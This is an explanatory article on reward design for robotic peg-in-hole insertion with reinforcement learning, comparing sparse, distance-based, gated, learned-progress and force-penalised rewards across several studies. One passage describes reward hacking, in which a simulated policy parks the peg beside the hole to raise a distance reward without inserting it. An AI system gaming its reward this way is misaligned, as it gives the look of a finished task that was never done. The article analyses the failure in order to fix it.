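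Programmed search patterns do not necessarily solve the problem. Ma and colleagues simulated four conventional controllers, including one that moves the peg in a spiral around the hole's estimated position. The controllers succeeded in 20% to 29% of trials, compared with 92% for policies trained by reinforcement learning with force readings. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to these controllers because the researchers did not tune them for each clearance.

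### Making a sparse reward workable

SERL, a software package from 2024, made sparse rewards practical for insertion on real arms. It typically starts with about 20 human demonstrations. The learning program then draws half of each training batch from the demonstrations and half from the robot's own attempts.

Demonstrations give the program successful insertions to learn from before the robot has made any. The program first learns that the movement just before success is valuable, then the movement before that, and so on back through the demonstration. If the robot reaches a similar state in its own attempts, the program can estimate which movements lead towards the hole.

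Demonstrations cover only the situations the demonstrator encountered. HIL-SERL, a successor from 2025, also lets a person take over while the robot is training. If the robot wedges the peg at an angle absent from the demonstrations, the person can free the peg and finish the insertion. The training data then include a success that starts from the wedged position.

*SymmGrid* (Everett, Gunter and colleagues, 2026) shortened training by copying the robot's experience. If the arm, peg and hole all moved 5 cm to the left, the same actions would still insert the peg, and the wrist cameras would record nearly the same images. The program therefore stores each step of an attempt 729 times, once for each position on a 27-by-27 grid. Each version keeps the same actions, images and rewards and changes only the recorded positions.

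On a real Franka arm with a sparse reward and 20 demonstrations, training with the new method reached 100% success after an average of 18.5 minutes, compared with 26 for SERL. In separate tests of 50 insertions, the new method reached 90% success after 15.9 minutes and SERL after 20.1. Each average comes from five training runs, which is a lot for a real robot. But SERL's developers had reported 60 minutes for the same kind of task, and Everett and colleagues could not explain why SERL learned so much faster on their arm. Differences between laboratories can apparently be larger than the one between these two methods.

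Copying an attempt also copies its faults, so one forced insertion becomes 729, all with the same reward as a gentle one. The policy has no direct reading of force either, because its inputs for this task are camera images and the position, orientation and velocity of the gripper and its fingers.

### How a distance reward misleads

A reward for moving closer to the target gives feedback at every step, even before the robot first succeeds. In peg insertion, however, the straight line to the target often passes through the workpiece.

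Suppose the target is 20 mm below the surface, and the tip of the peg is 20 mm above the surface and 5 mm off-centre. The distance to the target is √(40² + 5²), or 40.3 mm. If the arm moves the peg sideways until it is directly over the hole, the distance falls only to 40.0 mm. If the arm instead moves straight down and presses the peg against the surface, the distance falls to √(20² + 5²), or 20.6 mm. The reward therefore improves far more when the arm presses the peg down in the wrong place than when it lines the peg up with the hole.

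Once the peg is on the surface, the reward does little to guide it towards the hole. Sliding the peg 5 mm into line with the hole shortens the distance by only 0.6 mm. If friction holds the peg in place, the arm has to lift it first, and lifting it by 1 mm adds almost 1 mm to the distance. The reward is still highest when the peg is fully inserted, as the designer intended, but a robot that learns through small improvements may never get there.

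Ma and colleagues saw a related failure in simulation. Their distance reward used the average distance between four points along the peg and the corresponding points on a fully inserted peg. When the policy could not get the peg into the hole, it placed the peg beside the part containing the hole, close to its final height. This raised the reward without inserting the peg, which they describe as reward hacking. The fault is in how the reward describes the goal rather than the path, because any accurate check of the final state would reject a peg standing beside the hole.

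They replaced the distance with separate scores for horizontal position, rotation and height:

r = w_xy r_xy + w_R r_R + w_z m_xy m_R r_z

The weights w set the importance of each score. Each score rises as its error d shrinks, following the formula 1/(e^{kd} + b + e^{−kd}), where k and b are constants. The two factors m act as gates on the reward for moving down:

m_xy = e^{−κ d_xy}

m_R = 1 if the rotation is within a set limit, and 0 otherwise

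The published settings for a hexagonal peg are a κ of 100 per metre and a rotation limit of 1 degree. A peg 5 mm off-centre therefore gets 61% of the reward for height, and one 15 mm off-centre gets 22%. The full reward also has small penalties for large or abrupt actions and bonuses for reaching each of three depths in the hole.

The table applies these settings to the peg example, assuming that the rotation is correct and that a peg standing beside the workpiece is 15 mm from the centre of the hole. It leaves out the rotation score, penalties and bonuses.

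| Position of the peg | Distance to target | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start, 5 mm off-centre | 40.3 mm | 0.79 |
| Lined up, still 20 mm above the surface | 40.0 mm | 0.92 |
| Pressed on the surface, 5 mm off-centre | 20.6 mm | 0.99 |
| Lined up at the surface | 20.0 mm | 1.24 |
| Beside the workpiece, at the target height | 15.0 mm | 0.73 |
| Fully inserted | 0 mm | 1.46 |

The peg beside the workpiece scores higher under the distance reward than it would at any other position short of insertion, but under the gated reward it scores lower than a peg that has not moved.

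The gates do not stop the robot from pressing on the surface, which still scores slightly higher than waiting above the hole. But sliding the peg into line now raises the reward from 0.99 to 1.24. This makes insertion easier to learn, but it also rewards the robot for dragging the peg across the workpiece until it drops in. If the surface has a delicate finish, the designer would need another reward term to discourage dragging.

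Ma and colleagues compared the rewards on a simulated hexagonal hole with 0.1 mm of clearance. One version of the distance reward used a two-stage curriculum, in which the robot first learned to reach a target 20 mm above the real one and then trained on the real one. The table gives success rates at the end of training, averaged over three runs.

| Reward | Without force readings | With force readings |
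|---|---|---|
| Distance, real target throughout | 0% | Near 0% |
| Distance, two-stage curriculum | 45.9% | 96.5% |
| Gated | 70.8% | 98.2% |

The gated reward improved on the two-stage curriculum by about 25 percentage points when the policy had no force readings, but by only 1.7 points when it had them. A policy that can sense contact seems able to overcome most of the distance reward's remaining weaknesses once the curriculum has helped it get started.

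### Less force without a force reward

The policies from Ma and colleagues worked on a real arm without further training. One policy, trained only on the simulated hexagonal peg, also completed 152 of 160 trials with gears, USB plugs and other connectors. These results are strong evidence that the gated reward leads to real insertions rather than behaviour that only scores well in the simulator.

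They also measured force in one real experiment, where two policies tried to insert a hexagonal peg with 0.02 mm of clearance, one with force readings from the fingertips and one without. Both used an estimate of the hole's position that was wrong by up to 3 mm.

| Policy | Successful insertions | Average peak force |
|---|---|---|
| Without force readings | 31 of 45 | 3.08 N |
| With force readings | 38 of 45 | 2.65 N |

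The reward has no term for contact force, so the reduction seems to come from what the policy could sense. With a force reading, the robot can detect that the peg is pressing on the rim and move the peg sideways. Some of the reduction may come from the higher success rate, since the averages include failed attempts and a robot may press harder when it is stuck.

Rough handling can also make insertion into a tight hole fail. In one trial with an L-shaped peg, a policy without force readings pressed so hard while searching that the peg tilted badly and did not go in. A success reward discourages force that makes the insertion fail, but not force that helps the peg go in.

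A policy trained with force readings may not learn to obey a particular force limit. To help their policy work with different sensors, Ma and colleagues multiplied its force readings by a random number between 0 and 2 in each simulated attempt, and set them to zero in 30% of attempts. A reading of 10 newtons could therefore mean any force from 5 newtons upwards. The policy could still learn which way to move after contact, but it would have difficulty learning to stay below 15 newtons.

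### Learning progress from setbacks

The gated reward needs the exact positions of the peg and hole, which a simulator can provide. On a real arm, a learned model can estimate progress from camera images instead. But if its training labels rise steadily with time, it may keep raising the score when the robot is stuck or has dropped the peg.

*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adds labels for these setbacks. If a cup slips out of the gripper and lands back on the table, it is hard to say what percentage of the task remains, but the robot has clearly made less progress than just before the slip. The model learns from such comparisons between moments in the same attempt. It also uses ordinary timing labels from smooth, successful attempts, so its scores cover the range from 0 to 1.

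The relations come from four kinds of event:

| Event | What the model should learn |
|---|---|
| Stall | Progress stays about the same |
| Setback and recovery | Progress is lower during the setback than before it or after the recovery |
| No further progress | Progress does not rise above its earlier level |
| Setback without recovery | Progress stays below its earlier level |

For a setback followed by a recovery, the training loss at a moment t during the setback is

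L = max(0, p_t − min(p_a, p_r) + m)²

Here p_a is the model's score before the setback, p_r is its score after the recovery, and m is the required margin. Suppose the scores are 0.70 before a slip and 0.75 after the robot recovers, and the margin is 0.10. If the model scores the slip at 0.72, the loss is 0.12², or 0.0144. The loss is zero if the slip's score is 0.60 or lower.

These labels may suit careful insertion better than reversed videos, which can make any backward movement look like lost progress. Nie and colleagues count a missed grasp as a setback only if the robot was already holding the object. By the same reasoning, an arm that touches the rim of a hole and backs off has not lost progress, because the peg was never in the hole.

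The labels still do not distinguish a gentle insertion from a forced one. If an arm forces a peg in without stalling or slipping, the attempt has no events to mark. It counts as a normal success, and its progress labels rise steadily to 1.

Nie and colleagues tested the labels on four simulated household tasks. They measured the average success rate over all of training, which is higher when a robot learns sooner.

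| Labels used to train the reward model | Average success during training |
|---|---|
| Timing only | 19.6% |
| Timing and preferences between whole attempts | 19.4% |
| Timing and relations within attempts | 36.7% |
| Relations within attempts only | 8.3% |

Preferences did not help, even though the model that learned from them picked the successful attempt in about 95% of new pairs. The reward depends on changes in progress from one moment to the next, and a model can rank complete attempts well without estimating these changes accurately. Relations alone did worst because the model gave almost the same score to every image. The scores were often in the right order, but the differences were too small to guide training.

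Even the best combination often missed setbacks. In failed attempts with a lasting setback, it scored later images lower than the image before the setback in only 54% of comparisons, compared with 42% for the model trained on timing alone. At least on these tasks, a fairly small improvement in detecting setbacks accompanied a large improvement in learning.

### Faster insertion on a real arm

Nie and colleagues then used SERL to train a Franka arm on three insertion tasks: inserting a power plug, pressing a memory module into its slot, and picking up an Ethernet connector and inserting it into a port. Training for each task started with 20 demonstrations and 10 attempts with human help. The learned reward models also trained on 10 recordings of the task, five successful and five suboptimal.

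After 30 minutes of training, the average success rates were:

| Reward | Success on the three insertion tasks |
|---|---|
| Sparse success reward only | 23.3% |
| Success reward plus Robometer's progress score | 37.8% |
| Success reward plus Event2Reward's progress score | 60.0% |

Each average covers nine training runs and 180 test attempts. This is good evidence that the new progress model speeds up learning on these tasks, especially since Robometer was trained on the same ten recordings.

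In another experiment with the power plug, the robot first succeeded in ten training attempts in a row after 15 minutes with Event2Reward and about 45 minutes with the sparse reward. This comparison is much weaker because it rests on one run per method. Two runs with equally good policies could also reach ten in a row at quite different times by luck, since a policy that succeeds 80% of the time has only an 11% chance of getting through any given ten attempts without a failure.

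The program adds the progress score to the success reward as potential-based shaping, with the final score set to zero, so the shaping can change how quickly the robot learns but not which policy is best.

This protects the robot's training from some errors in the progress model. Even if the model gives a high score to a plug resting beside the socket, the robot gains nothing overall by leaving it there. But the same protection prevents the model from making a gentle insertion worth more than a forced one.

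### Adding force to the score

A designer can discourage rough insertion more directly by including force in the reward. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Visual Reinforcement Learning-Based Separate Primitive Policy for Peg-in-Hole Tasks* for two simulated pegs with X-shaped and V-shaped cross-sections.

Their method, S2P, trains one policy to position the peg and another to move it up or down. The two policies take turns until the peg is in. The reward rises in stages, from approaching the hole to lining up the peg, inserting it and reaching the bottom. A penalty applies whenever the force f exceeds 15 newtons:

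r_f = −w_f (f − 15)

The weight w_f is 0.8 for the X-shaped peg, so a push of 22 newtons subtracts 5.6 from the reward at each step. The robot receives between 3 and 4 per step while the peg is lined up above the hole, so pushing that hard without result leaves it with less reward than waiting. Completing the insertion gives 10, so if the hard push completes it, the robot still receives 4.4 for that step. This is slightly more than it would have received by waiting, so the penalty discourages excessive force but does not rule it out.

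S2P learned both tasks with the penalty almost as quickly as without it. Two other methods and a version of S2P built on a different learning algorithm failed to learn them. Adding a path requirement can therefore make a task too hard for some algorithms even when a solution exists. The robot may need to touch the rim many times before it learns to insert the peg, and the penalty can discourage those early contacts.

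The policy receives only camera images. The simulator supplies the force used to calculate the penalty, so the policy has to learn which movements are likely to cause too much force without sensing it. On a real arm, S2P policies completed 199 of 200 insertions with five peg shapes. Xu and colleagues report success rates but not the forces the trained policies applied, so their results show that a robot can learn to insert a peg despite a force penalty but don't show how well it stays below the limit.

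A single penalty also requires the designer to decide in advance how much extra force to accept for a given gain in success. *Skill-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning of Industrial Robot Tasks* (Mayr, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by keeping objectives such as task performance and safety separate, which for a peg could be successful insertion and applied force. A person then chooses a trade-off after seeing which combinations are possible. Constrained reinforcement learning also keeps the objectives separate, but the designer still sets a limit before training.

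The robot follows a readable plan made of programmed skills, such as moving to a point or searching in a spiral. The learning program adjusts the settings of these skills in simulation. It then presents the Pareto-optimal settings, those for which it found no alternative that was better on one objective and at least as good on the others.

Suppose, for example, that it finds four ways to insert a peg:

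| Setting | Success rate | Peak force |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 14 N |
| B | 94% | 11 N |
| C | 90% | 6 N |
| D | 85% | 9 N |

Setting D is not worth considering, because C succeeds more often and uses less force. The other three are Pareto-optimal. An operator might choose A for a steel pin and C for a fragile connector.

This method can also find choices that a weighted reward would miss. If the designer subtracts a fixed penalty for each newton from the success rate, B never has the highest score, because it beats A only if the penalty is more than about 1.7 percentage points per newton and beats C only if the penalty is less than 0.8. Yet an operator may want B if the part can withstand 11 newtons but not 14.

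Mayr and colleagues tested their method on pushing an object and inserting a peg with a real KUKA arm. They report that in both tasks it found better settings for the robot's skills than human operators did by trying them on the arm. This supports the claim that automatic search in simulation can tune a robot better than manual trial and error. It does not show that the robot was more skilful or gentler than a person, because the operators did not insert the peg by hand. The objectives came from a person rather than a learned reward model.

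### Arriving at the inserted state and inserting as intended

The four studies from 2026 all measured success, but only one reported contact force.

| Study | Force in the training reward | Contact force in the results | Maximum length of an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues | No | No | 100 steps |
| Ma and colleagues | No | Peak force in one real experiment | 20 seconds in one simulated comparison |
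| Nie and colleagues | No | No | 190 to 400 steps, depending on the insertion task |
| Xu and colleagues | Above 15 N, in two simulated tasks | No | 200 steps |

None of the four gives the number of tries per insertion or reports damage to the parts. The number of tries could be large. S2P moves vertically at every second step, so a 200-step attempt could include up to 100 vertical movements.

Everett and colleagues used a learned success classifier as the reward in a separate task, moving a ball between trays, but only Nie and colleagues used a learned model of progress. In their insertion tasks, a human operator judged success by whether the part was fully seated, so their robots did reach the required end state more often after 30 minutes. The test was fairly simple, though. For example, the operator counted the memory module as inserted even if its retaining clips had not engaged. The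 operator could also stop motion that looked unsafe, a safeguard separate from the learned reward.

A learned reward has therefore helped robots reach the inserted state sooner, but these studies do not show that it makes them insert parts as a designer would want. A robot trained with Event2Reward might be gentler than one trained with a sparse reward because it spends less time stuck against the socket, or rougher if the progress score leads it to a forceful shortcut. Success rates cannot distinguish these possibilities. A fairer test would compare policies with similar success rates and record peak force, marks on the parts and the number of tries.
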